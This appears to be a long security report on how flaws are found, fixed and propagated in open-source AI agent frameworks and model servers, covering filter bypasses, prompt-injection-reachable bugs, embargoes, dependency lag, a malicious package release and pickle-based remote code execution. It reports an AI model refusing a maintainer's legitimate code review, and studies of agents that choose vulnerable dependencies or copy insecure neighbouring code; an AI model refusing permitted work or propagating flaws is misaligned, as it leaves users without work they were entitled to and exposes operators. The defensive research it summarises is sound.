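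The filter that decides which commands the agent may run had a similar history. Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers fixed three ways to bypass it in separate commits. All three existed because the filter checked a command's text, which the operating system's shell can interpret differently. Fixing one such mismatch leaves the others open, and the maintainers can't be certain they have found them all. A lasting fix would require the filter to determine what the command will do.

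Flaws can also be more serious in combination. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker get from the agent's tool call to running code on the user's machine. Each part of OpenClaw had relied on another to do the checking. Maintainers normally triage reports one by one, so they can easily underrate flaws like these.

Some independent evidence suggests that OpenClaw's flaws kept repeating. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for two code scanners, based only on the 229 advisories published before April, and tested them on 217 later ones. With its standard rules, one scanner flagged a file involved in the fix for 22 per cent of the later advisories, and the other did so for 14 per cent. The added rules raised those figures to 67 and 75 per cent. The test was generous, because any warning in the right file counted,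 even if it concerned something else. When the researchers ran the added rules on the current code and checked 50 warnings by hand, only six were real problems. Still, the rules would not have done so well on the later advisories if the new flaws had been of entirely different kinds.

Local fixes are faster than redesigns. A maintainer receiving a dozen advisories a day can remove one bad check in an afternoon, whereas a redesign might take weeks and leave known holes open in the meantime. Redesigns can also lock out legitimate users. Even the small Telegram fix would have broken existing set-ups that listed people by username, so the maintainers wrote a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with the account number. And if the redesign uses a shared check, one mistake in it would affect every adapter. Patching first and redesigning afterwards is probably sensible, but the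 second wave of reports came before the maintainers had finished patching the holes from the first.

### Ordinary flaws and flaws that need a model

Most published flaws in AI projects are of familiar kinds. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). In an injection flaw, a program treats someone's data as code or commands. Deserialisation means rebuilding a program's objects from stored data. LangChain's December flaw was in this process.

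Shifat and colleagues then drew a random sample of 100 advisories from packages that were clearly or possibly built for language models. Two researchers labelled each one using a list of AI risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. An advisory could have several labels:

- 44 involved the supply chain, which covers compromised or flawed models, data, tools and dependencies.
- 20 involved excessive agency, where the model has more power than it should.
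- 18 involved prompt injection.

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. This is limited evidence that none exists, because advisories take their weakness labels from an existing catalogue, and a new type of flaw would probably be filed under the closest existing label. GitHub's advisories also have no field for whether a model plays a part in an attack, so the researchers had to read the advisories to find out. An operator who wants to know which flaws an injected web page could trigger has to do the same.

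*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a flaw only if an attack on it had to go through a language model. It started with 2,888 flaws linked to 230 open-source AI components, and only 41 qualified. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated. Such flaws are rare in the public record, but 21 of the 41 were rated critical.

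The researchers also tested whether AI agents could repair the flaws. They combined five repair tools with four models into 20 set-ups, and accepted a patch only if it blocked every version of the attack and kept the software's normal functions working. On average, the set-ups fixed 25.8 per cent of the flaws. The best, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of 41. The average success rate was 10.8 percentage points higher for 75 other flaws in AI software that didn't need a model. One reason may be that the flaws that needed a model took larger fixes. The developers' own median patch changed 43 lines for those flaws and 14 for the others.

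Many of the failed patches met only one of the two requirements. Depending on the repair tool, 27 to 44 per cent of failures left a way to attack, and 11 to 25 per cent broke something that used to work. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, a model could write a database query that created files in places it shouldn't have been able to. A repair agent blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless queries. LlamaIndex's developers had instead configured the database to block the dangerous operation, however the query was worded. The repair agent had made much the same mistake as the designers of OpenClaw's command filter, who also checked the text rather than the action it would cause.

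Newer models would probably fix more of these flaws than the four models in the study did. But maintainers would still need tests for both requirements before accepting a generated patch, and writing those tests requires much of the expertise that the repair agent is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fixes missing from releases and records

Merging a fix into the main branch doesn't protect people who install releases. Maintainers often have to backport it, which means copying the change into a released version they still support. LangChain's December 2025 patch, for example, went into two release lines.

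Other projects fix a vulnerability on their main branch but forget to include the fix in a release. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the company Orca Security, searches for these omissions, which he calls backport gaps, by checking whether security fixes on a project's main branch are missing from its latest release. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said that his automated scans had produced results "in the thousands". That is an informal figure for open-source software in general, and such scans can also flag fixes for code that was never in the release. But even a much smaller number of real gaps would be worrying, because attackers can use the fix on the main branch to find the weakness in the released version. In Nisimi's most serious cases, the commit message included the security advisory's identifier, which made the gap easy to find.

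Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting the fix to older versions is mostly manual, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label that triggers an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails without anyone noticing. Small teams also tend to put new features ahead of this maintenance. Before closing an advisory, a project could check that every supported version contains the fix, which would catch many missed backports.

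Maintainers sometimes publish an advisory before they release the fix. One maintainer on the oss-sec mailing list described publishing advisories days or weeks before an official release included the fix. Linux distributions apply the patch to their own copies and ship it the same day, but people who install an agent framework directly from a package registry have to wait for the release or apply the patch themselves. There may also be no patch to apply. A study by Alfadel and others of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages, cited by Shifat and colleagues, found that more than half of the flaws were still unfixed when they became public.

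When maintainers fix a vulnerability without publishing an advisory, the release notes may mention only "improved input handling", so operators have no reason to install the release quickly. Scanners report no problem because they have no advisory to compare with the installed version. Maintainers of modified copies don't know that they should copy the fix. Nobody knows how common silent fixes are among agent projects, since researchers would need the missing advisories to count them.

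The CVE can be late too. Craig-Wood reported that GitHub used to assign one to rclone's advisories in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so he publishes releases with "CVE-PENDING" in the list of changes. People who read the list will know to update, but a scanner that relies on CVEs will miss the flaw until the identifier arrives. Databases then add further delays. The LangChain advisory took six months to reach the Python community's database. An operator can reduce this risk by using a scanner that reads several databases and following the project's own advisories.

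### Why embargoes are losing their value

When open-source maintainers publish a fix, attackers can compare the code before and after the change to work out what was wrong, and users remain exposed until they update. Maintainers try to shorten this dangerous period with an embargo, in which they prepare the fix, the release and the advisory privately and publish them together. This means fewer people can review the fix.

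Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and OCaml maintainer, had to make this choice in August 2026. The flaw was in cohttp, an OCaml package for web servers, and could let outsiders read files they shouldn't. It isn't an agent project, but the story would be much the same for one. OCaml security team's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) give the dates:

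| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security team receives a private report |
| 14 August | Madhavapeddy posts a proposed fix in public |
| 20 August | The maintainers publish the fixed release and an advisory |
| 29 August | The CVE appears |

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) explains that he posted a security fix publicly, without drawing attention to it, so that more people could review it. In the past, he would have considered a release within a week or two reasonable. This time, about ten minutes after he posted the fix, his own web server began receiving requests trying to exploit the same kind of flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public repositories for security fixes. His explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove that the fix prompted the requests, because scanners constantly send similar ones to public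 web servers.

Before examining the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy pointed an AI agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the affected code and told it roughly what sort of problem to look for. The agent found several related flaws and wrote a working attack on a local test server in under a minute. An attacker with the same hint could have done this before any fix was public. Madhavapeddy contrasts this with an earlier study in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws with their CVE descriptions but only 7 per cent without them. He argues that today's agents need much less than a full description, and that a question on a mailing list or an odd commit may be enough.

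If he is right, secrecy protects users only while nobody outside the embargo suspects a vulnerability. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his main answer as faster patching and releases. He would keep human triage but endorses using models to help maintainers find, check and fix weak code before anyone attacks it, so that scarce reviewing time goes into lasting repairs. He also complains that maintainers lack access to the strongest models. Claude Fable refused to examine the cohttp code for him because he wasn't in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, so he used DeepSeek instead.

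Madhavapeddy notes that Google gets fixes to Chrome users quickly by building small, frequent updates into the browser. OCaml's maintainers can't copy this, he says, because they don't control the machines that run their software. Maintainers of agent frameworks have the same problem.

Other maintainers would go further. One proposal in a May 2026 thread in the Openwall archive (Openwall, 2026) was to stop using embargoes for flaws that researchers find with a language model, on the assumption that others can easily find them too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Obenour, 2026) quotes the Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau, who already removes unneeded details from commit messages, merges the fix and publishes a release. This gets the fix out quickly, but removing the details probably hides the fix more from downstream maintainers than from attackers, who can have a model read every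 change.

Another option, which CNCF suggests, is to keep a list of users to notify privately before publishing a vulnerability. In May 2026, maintainers of Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, discussed replacing their public notices of upcoming security releases with a private list open to anyone with a plausible production use (Bytecode Alliance chat archive, 2026). Such a list suits companies that run services for other people but would do little for someone running OpenClaw at home. The risk of a leak also grows with each new member.

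Nobody has good figures on how often attackers find a flaw independently during an embargo, so abandoning embargoes altogether would be premature. A subtle flaw that took an expert weeks to find may still be worth keeping secret. A 90-day embargo is much harder to justify when a model found the flaw in minutes, since an attacker's model could do the same. For such flaws, an agent project would do better to have a few trusted people review the fix privately for a few days, then publish the fix, the release and the advisory on the same day.

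## Dependency lag: how a fixed package reaches the projects that use it

When a package's maintainers release a fix, the projects that use the package keep running the old version until a person or an automated tool installs the new one. How soon that happens depends partly on people's habits and partly on which versions each project is set to accept.

### Ranges, pins and lockfiles

A project lists its dependencies in a manifest file, with a rule for which versions of each it accepts. A version range accepts any release within its limits. Microsoft Agent Framework, for example, accepts the hyperlight-sandbox package from version 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.10, according to the release notes republished by Releasebot. A pin accepts only one version. In Python, "agent-framework==1.26.0" is a pin, and "agent-framework>=1.26" is a range with no upper limit.

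Developers who accept a range of versions rely on maintainers to number releases correctly. By convention, a move from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1 means a fix, a move to 2.4.0 means a new feature, and a move to 3.0.0 means a change that may break existing programs. A range from 2.3.0 to anything below 3.0 should therefore include fixes but no breaking changes. Maintainers sometimes break things in a small release anyway, so cautious developers pin an exact version.

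JavaScript's main package manager, npm, installs the newest release that each version rule allows by default, as *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (2018) explains. Two installations of the same project a week apart can therefore contain different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package installed, including transitive dependencies, so that later builds use the same versions.

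A lockfile can also delay a fix that the manifest's version range allows, because it keeps the old version in place until someone updates the file. Installers generally ignore the lockfiles of the packages they install, so a framework's lockfile determines which versions its maintainers build and test with, but not which versions its users get.

A pin in the framework's manifest can prevent its users from installing a fixed version of a library. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, so if the framework pins the old version and an application requires the fixed one, the installer reports a conflict and stops. Some installers let the application's developer override the pin, but the framework's maintainers may never have tested it with the fixed version.

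Pins make more sense between packages that the same people release together. Read (2026) notes in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that the main agent-framework package pins agent-framework-core to an exact version. A fix to the core package still reaches users of the main package only when Microsoft releases a new version of both.

Many packages can be waiting for the same fix. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) mapped the dependencies among 13,486 packages related to language models. Critical flaws could reach an average of 142.1 packages at the second layer of the dependency trees and 237.8 at the third. Transformers, a popular library for running language models, could pass a flaw to more than 1,300 packages. These figures are upper limits, since a package may exclude the flawed version or never call the flawed code.

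### Technical lag and the exposure window

Technical lag can be measured in time or in versions, while the exposure window is always a length of time:

lag in time = release date of newest suitable version − release date of installed version

lag in versions = number of suitable releases newer than the installed one

exposure window = installation date of the fix − release date of the fix

Measuring lag requires choosing a suitable release to compare against. *PVAC* (2024) calls this choosing a "gold standard" and notes that it differs between systems. An operator whose programs work only with version 2 of a library might compare against the newest 2.x release and ignore version 3. Researchers also measure lag in different units. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026), a review of the field, lists measures including days, missed versions, and separate counts of major and minor versions.

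The 2018 npm study used another clock. It measured how long a dependency rule had been blocking a newer version, and gave each release the largest lag among its dependencies:

lag of a release = max(lag of dependency 1, ..., lag of dependency n)

A release with twenty current dependencies and one that is two years behind therefore has a lag of two years.

An invented example shows how these measures differ. An application depends on a framework that pins version 2.3.0 of a library. The application's developer refreshes its lockfile on the first Monday of each month.

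| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The library's maintainers release 2.3.0, which has an undiscovered flaw |
| 4 March | They release 2.3.1, which fixes it |
| 8 April | The framework's maintainers move their pin to 2.3.1 and publish a release |
| 4 May | The application's developer refreshes the lockfile |
| 11 May | An operator installs the updated application |

On 20 March, the application is one version behind. Its lag in time is 51 days, the gap between the two library releases, and won't change until the library's next release. By the npm study's measure, the lag is 16 days, because the pin has been blocking 2.3.1 since 4 March, but this lag grows every day.

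The operator's exposure window is 68 days:

35 days for the framework + 26 for the application + 7 for the operator = 68 days

If the framework had instead accepted any version from 2.3.0 up to but not including 3.0, the developer would have picked up the fix on 6 April, and the operator could have installed it on 13 April, after 40 days. The pin delayed the fix by four weeks because the framework's release came two days after the April refresh.

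A long lag isn't always dangerous, because a package can be two years out of date and have no known flaw, while one that is a single version behind can have a critical flaw. *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* (2024) therefore measures "time out of date" separately from "post fix exposure time". Neither measure covers code that developers have copied into their own project, because that code doesn't appear in the manifest.

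### Why the median update time misleads

Suppose ten projects use a package with a newly fixed flaw. Four of them update after 5, 9, 13 and 40 days, and the other six still haven't updated a year later. The median delay among the four that updated is 11 days, which understates the lag because it leaves out the other six. After 11 days, eight of the ten projects are still exposed.

A survival curve avoids this mistake by keeping every project in the count. It shows the share of projects that still haven't updated at each point after the fix:

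| Days since the fix | Projects still exposed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 13 | 70% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 365 | 60% |

The curve never falls to 50 per cent, so the median update time for all ten projects is more than a year. Projects were exposed for an average of about 226 days during that year, which is the area under the curve.

Real studies can't always watch every project for the same length of time. Some fixes came out only a month before the researchers collected their data, and some repositories disappear. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each project for as long as the researchers could observe it:

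S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all update times tᵢ up to t

S(t) is the estimated share still exposed at time t, dᵢ is the number of projects that update at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still exposed and under observation just before then. If one of the six projects that stayed exposed had disappeared on day 10, the project that updated on day 13 would be one of seven exposed projects under observation instead of one of eight. The estimate after day 40 would then be 57 per cent instead of 60.

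The method assumes that projects that disappear would have updated about as fast as the rest. That is doubtful for abandoned software, so the share still exposed may be higher than estimated.

### What the studies measured

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models, including Qwen and StarCoder. These repositories contain code for training or running a model rather than agent frameworks, and many are research projects whose developers may not have planned to maintain them for years.

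The researchers report that 33 of the 52 repositories had dependency files, and that 25 of those 33 (75.8 per cent) listed a vulnerable version. A table in the same paper puts the number with dependency files at 30, so the denominator is a little uncertain. A repository also counted as vulnerable if its version range allowed a vulnerable version, even if a new installation would have picked a safe one.

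Liu and colleagues found vulnerable versions in 19.8 per cent of pins and 28.5 per cent of ranges, and conclude that ranges carry more security risk. I don't think the figures show that. A pin to a vulnerable version installs it every time, whereas a range that includes one vulnerable version and ten later, safe ones will normally install a safe one.

Only nine of the 52 repositories (17.3 per cent) had merged any changes related to vulnerabilities. They merged 100 such changes, 79 of which updated a dependency. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest took 502 days. The researchers found the changes by searching for words such as "security" and "CVE", so they would have missed routine updates that happened to include a fix.

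Like the median in the example, the 11-day median leaves out projects that never updated. Liu and colleagues drew a survival curve, but only from updates that maintainers had merged. The number of security changes in a repository was also almost perfectly correlated with its GitHub stars (0.97). The 11-day median therefore probably describes a few popular projects with active maintainers.

Larger studies of ordinary software found much longer delays. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes research on 2,224 Python projects, more than half of which relied on at least one vulnerable package. Moving to a safe version took seven months. For npm, *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) cites an average lag of seven to nine months after 2015.

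| Software | What the researchers measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python projects | Time to move to a safe version | 7 months | *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* |
| npm packages | Time to adopt a new release of any kind | 7 to 9 months on average | *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* |
| npm packages | Time out of date | Under 582 days for half of packages, up to 4,495 days | *How Quickly Do Development Teams Update Their Vulnerable Dependencies?* |
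| Language-model repositories | Time to merge a security update, for updates that happened | 11 days (median) | Liu and colleagues |

The figure for Python projects comes closest to measuring an exposure window. The npm figures cover all updates, most of which don't fix a security flaw, so comparing them with the Python figure wouldn't show which registry's users respond faster to a flaw. In the 2024 study, which compared registries directly, PyPI packages were out of date for less time on average than packages on npm or Cargo, Rust's registry. One possible reason is that npm packages tend to have more dependencies, each of which can become outdated.

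Much of the delay comes after the original maintainers fix a flaw. The 2024 overview cites npm research in which maintainers fixed flaws soon after discovery, but many packages that depended on theirs directly or indirectly took a long time to adopt the fix. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2019) extends such measurements to transitive users. A faster initial fix does little for these users if a project in between still pins the old version.

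A project can depend on an outdated package without being exposed to its flaw. The 2021 survey cites a report that 73.3 per cent of outdated clients didn't use the vulnerable code. It also notes that developers who know they aren't affected take longer to update. Waiting is reasonable for any single flaw that doesn't affect them, but it makes the upgrade larger and riskier when a later one does.

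There seems to be no comparable survival curve for agent frameworks. Boysel's count of unpatched CVEs in agent projects shows how many there were in one month, but not how long each had gone unpatched. My guess is that well-staffed frameworks do better than the seven-month figure and small plug-ins do worse.

### Versions chosen by AI tools

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code, and these agents often choose the dependencies too. In *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The changes came from pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, made by people and by agents such as Copilot, Devin and Claude Code. The researchers counted a version as vulnerable only if it had a flaw that was already public at the time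 of the pull request.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices needing a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies removed or repaired | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net reduction in vulnerable dependencies | −98 | 1,316 |

Agents therefore removed slightly fewer vulnerable dependencies than they added, while people removed three times as many as they added. The difference in major upgrades may matter more for lag. If the nearest safe release is a patch to the same version, a developer can often install it the same day. A major upgrade may require rewriting code, which gives the developer a reason to delay.

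People may have done more of the deliberate security work, so these numbers don't show that agents are worse at the same job. Singla and colleagues treat the human figures as context for that reason. The flaws in people's vulnerable choices were also more severe, with critical flaws making up 23.3 per cent of the total, against 12.0 per cent for agents. A patched version existed for 86.6 per cent of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a simple check before merging could have prevented most of them.

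In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for Python code with a version number beside each outside library. Depending on the model, between 36.7 and 55.7 per cent of the answers involved at least one library version with a known CVE.

The models specified package versions that were already old when their training data ended. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than that cutoff, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent cutoff, January 2026, but its median version dated from June 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to repeat older versions because those appear in far more documentation and example code. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, three-quarters of the version numbers given were 2.31.0.

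A project that accepts a package version suggested by a model can be two years behind from the start. The studies of PyPI and npm mostly concern projects that fall behind later, as new releases come out.

The headline percentages need careful reading because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded CVE, and more than half the questions dated from 2020 or 2021. When a model didn't specify a version, they assumed the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases were vulnerable too. For example, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6.45 per cent of libraries when asked to write a separate dependency file, yet 28.1 per cent of its answers counted as exposed. The figure was 46.2 per cent with versions written into the code. Old version choices probably explain much of the difference between the two figures, but they can't explain the 28.1 per cent.

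Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped. GPT-5.4's exposure fell from 46.2 to 44.0 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5 to 54.8. Giving them a list of safer versions lowered exposure much further, to 10.9 and 15.0 per cent respectively. The models tested all date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. Even so, a coding agent can look up current releases and advisories before it writes a version number, which seems more dependable than relying on its memory.

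### When the newest release is malicious

Installing updates automatically can put a project at risk, even though the evidence above seems to favour installing them as quickly as possible. When two unauthorised releases of Microsoft Agent Framework came out on 17 November 2026, the projects at risk were the ones set up to take the newest release.

Read, of the security company Wiz, and Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* give these times:

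| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | Version 1.26.1 appears on PyPI |
| 21:08 | Version 1.26.2 appears |
| By 21:13 | 1.26.1 is gone, and 1.26.2 is the latest release |
| About 21:30 | Both versions are gone |

The malicious packages placed a file where Python looks for start-up instructions. Whenever Python started in that environment, the file launched a program that collected passwords and access tokens, particularly for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and sent them to an outside website. The victim didn't have to run an agent or even import the framework.

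*Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) lists three ways users could have received the malicious code: installing or upgrading without a pin, running an automated build without a pin or lockfile, and merging an automated update. A loose version rule such as "agent-framework>=1.26" was enough to let it in, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Automated builds were particularly exposed because many install everything afresh and hold credentials for publishing software or managing cloud systems.

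The package had about 41,000 downloads a week, or an average of about 220 every 55 minutes. Read found that the attackers' website had captured at most 50 requests, but a single request could contain credentials for a whole company's cloud account.

How the attacker got publishing access isn't confirmed. Read found no matching release in the project's GitHub repository, which suggests that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI. Reviewing changes to the repository wouldn't have caught the upload.

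Software other than agent frameworks has this problem too. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned that malicious releases of axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, could have reached developers' computers and build systems through automatic dependency resolution.

The same rule can delay a fix and block an attack:

| Set-up | When a new fix arrives | When a malicious release arrives |
|---|---|---|
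| Range, with a fresh installation for every build | At the next build | At the next build |
| Range with a lockfile | When someone refreshes the lockfile | Only if someone refreshes it during the attack |
| Pin in the application | When the developer changes the pin | Only if the developer changes it during the attack |
| Pin in the framework | After the framework's next release and the application's next update | Only if the framework's maintainers adopt the bad version |

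For most applications, a version range with a lockfile is the best of these options. Developers can control when they update, and they don't have to wait for every upstream project to change a pin. If they pin only the framework, its own dependencies can still change at the next installation.

Recovery can also create lag. Taylor advises users who avoided the malicious versions to pin 1.26.0 until Microsoft gives further guidance. This is sensible while the repository is offline, but the pins will block the next genuine fix unless people remove them. Users who installed a malicious version have to replace their credentials and rebuild from a clean image. Deleting a package from PyPI doesn't delete the copies in companies' caches and internal mirrors, which could keep supplying it.

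### Waiting periods and security updates

With a waiting period, the installer or update tool ignores releases younger than a certain age. A one-day wait would have blocked both malicious versions of Microsoft's package with about 23 hours to spare.

Automated scanners can discover an attack even if every project waits to install new releases. Endor Labs says it detected both malicious releases within three minutes of publication. A subtler attack might go undetected for weeks, though, and a short wait wouldn't protect against it. One quickly detected attack doesn't show how many malicious releases different waiting periods would stop, and there is little research on this.

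The delay a waiting period adds is easier to estimate. A team that checks for updates every day and waits seven days gets each fix about seven days later. A team that checks every 28 days usually gets a fix at the same check as it would without the waiting period, because most new releases are already more than a week old by then. But about a quarter are younger and have to wait another 28 days, so the average added delay is still seven days. Waiting periods can also add up, since a framework's maintainers may wait a week before adopting a library's fix and an application's developer may wait another week before adopting the framework's release.

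A wait of a day or even a week is short compared with the seven-month delay in the Python study, but it is a long time to leave a serious flaw unpatched if attackers can exploit it within minutes of seeing the fix, as Madhavapeddy fears they now can. This is the argument for handling security updates separately, so that projects wait before adopting routine releases but adopt fixes for known vulnerabilities immediately.

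The exception should depend on an independent advisory, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. When the tool finds an advisory, it should install the version the advisory names as the fix, not the newest one. If an advisory had named 1.26.0 as the fix for an older flaw, a tool that installed the newest release on the evening of 17 November would have installed the malicious code, while one that installed 1.26.0 would have been safe.

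This approach depends on prompt and accurate advisories, which LangChain's December fix didn't get in every database. But a fix with no advisory would be treated as a routine update and arrive only a few days late. For an agent project, I would start with a lockfile, daily checks for advisories and a wait of one to three days for all other updates. Somebody still has to test and merge the updates, because a pull request that a tool opens within minutes can stay unmerged for a year.

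## Copied code and forks that updates do not reach

Developers also reuse code by copying it, and lockfiles, version ranges and update tools don't cover copied code. Scanners such as GitHub's Dependabot check only declared packages, so they miss a file copied from another project. When the original's maintainers fix that file, no tool updates the copy or warns the people using it.

A fork is a copy of a whole repository that other people develop separately. It inherits any flaws present at the split, but gets later fixes only if someone copies them over. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PANDA, a program analysis tool that began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU. QEMU's developers fixed a serious flaw, CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA still had it. OSV's database can identify vulnerable code by commit, but for this flaw it covers only the commits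 in QEMU's repository. PANDA's newer commits have different identifiers, so searching for them does not turn up the flaw.

### ShadowMQ in six model servers

Copying helped spread one serious flaw among model servers, the programs that run a language model and answer requests from other software. Anyone who runs an agent on their own copy of an open model needs such a server, though it isn't an agent framework itself. An attacker who takes over the server could read the agent's prompts and change the replies the agent acts on.

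The security company Oligo Security found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and later named the pattern ShadowMQ. An attack worked like this:

1. Llama Stack opened a network connection using ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and didn't check who was sending messages.
2. It read each message with a ZeroMQ function that passes the contents to pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.
3. A pickled object contains instructions for rebuilding it, which can call any function, including one that runs commands on the machine. The attacker's code therefore ran as soon as the server read the message.

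Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in five other projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no evidence of copying for Llama Stack or NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have made the same mistake independently.

| Project | Date of fix | Remedy | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
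| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine the default | Old engine still vulnerable |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | Added a check on who sent each message | Fixed |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack | Fixed |
| SGLang | None complete | Incomplete fixes | Partly fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | None | Unfixed |

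The remedies differ in how much they protect. JSON and msgpack store plain data and can't call a function, so switching to them removes the danger no matter who sends the message. NVIDIA's check keeps strangers out only while its key stays secret. The Hacker News pointed out that vLLM's maintainers had avoided the flaw without fixing it, so an operator who switched back to the old engine would be exposed again.

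Seven months passed between Meta's fix and the next one, partly because Oligo had to find and report the flaw separately in each project. According to Oligo, the remaining flaws had no CVEs, so scanners had nothing to match.

SGLang's maintainers have since fixed some of these flaws, but researchers keep finding more. On 5 November 2025, the month Oligo published its findings, a developer added an image-generation module to SGLang that also read network messages with pickle. Orca Security reported this flaw in February 2026, along with the same mistake in a module maintained by a different team. Orca counted more than 20 calls to pickle's loading function across the project. Both modules are optional, so an ordinary text-only server wasn't exposed to either flaw.

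CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, tried to contact SGLang's maintainers and wrote a patch for them, but it had received no reply when the flaws became public on 12 March. By 7 April, it was listing version 0.5.10 as the fix.

CERT/CC reported two more unprotected connections in May and July, in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). Neither had a patch at the time. On 30 July, CERT/CC described a way to bypass SGLang's filter for dangerous pickled objects. The filter relied on an incomplete list of forbidden functions. The maintainers had begun moving to msgpack by then, but pickle was still the default.

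Developers can also make this kind of mistake without copying anyone's code. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a similar flaw in LMCache, a caching tool for model servers. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6. So far nothing shows that LMCache's developers copied the code.

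### Coding agents that repeat nearby flaws

A coding agent can reproduce a flaw when it models new code on existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured this by giving agents the same tasks in repositories where the surrounding code was either secure or insecure.

In 96 backend tasks, the agent wrote a new web application in a repository that already contained up to five others, none of which it needed for the task. The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one task of each pair and insecure in the other.

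| | Backend tasks | C/C++ tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 3 | 5 |
| Attempts per model and version | 3 | 5 |
| What counted as success | Passed all functional and security tests | Compiled and withstood a known attack |
| Average gap between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
| Largest gap for any model | 12.5 points | 49.0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest C/C++ gap, succeeding in 91 per cent of attempts near secure code and 42 per cent near insecure code. In the backend tasks, Sun and colleagues also tested the agents with no neighbouring applications. Compared with that baseline, insecure ones lowered success by an average of 3.4 points and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Kinds of flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had little effect.

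Prompting changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, the C/C++ gap grew to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them to follow good security practice, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. The warning also made agents less likely to copy good practices from secure neighbouring code in the backend tasks.

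When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review vulnerable C/C++ code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases on average. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A routine review after each task could therefore catch many of these mistakes, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

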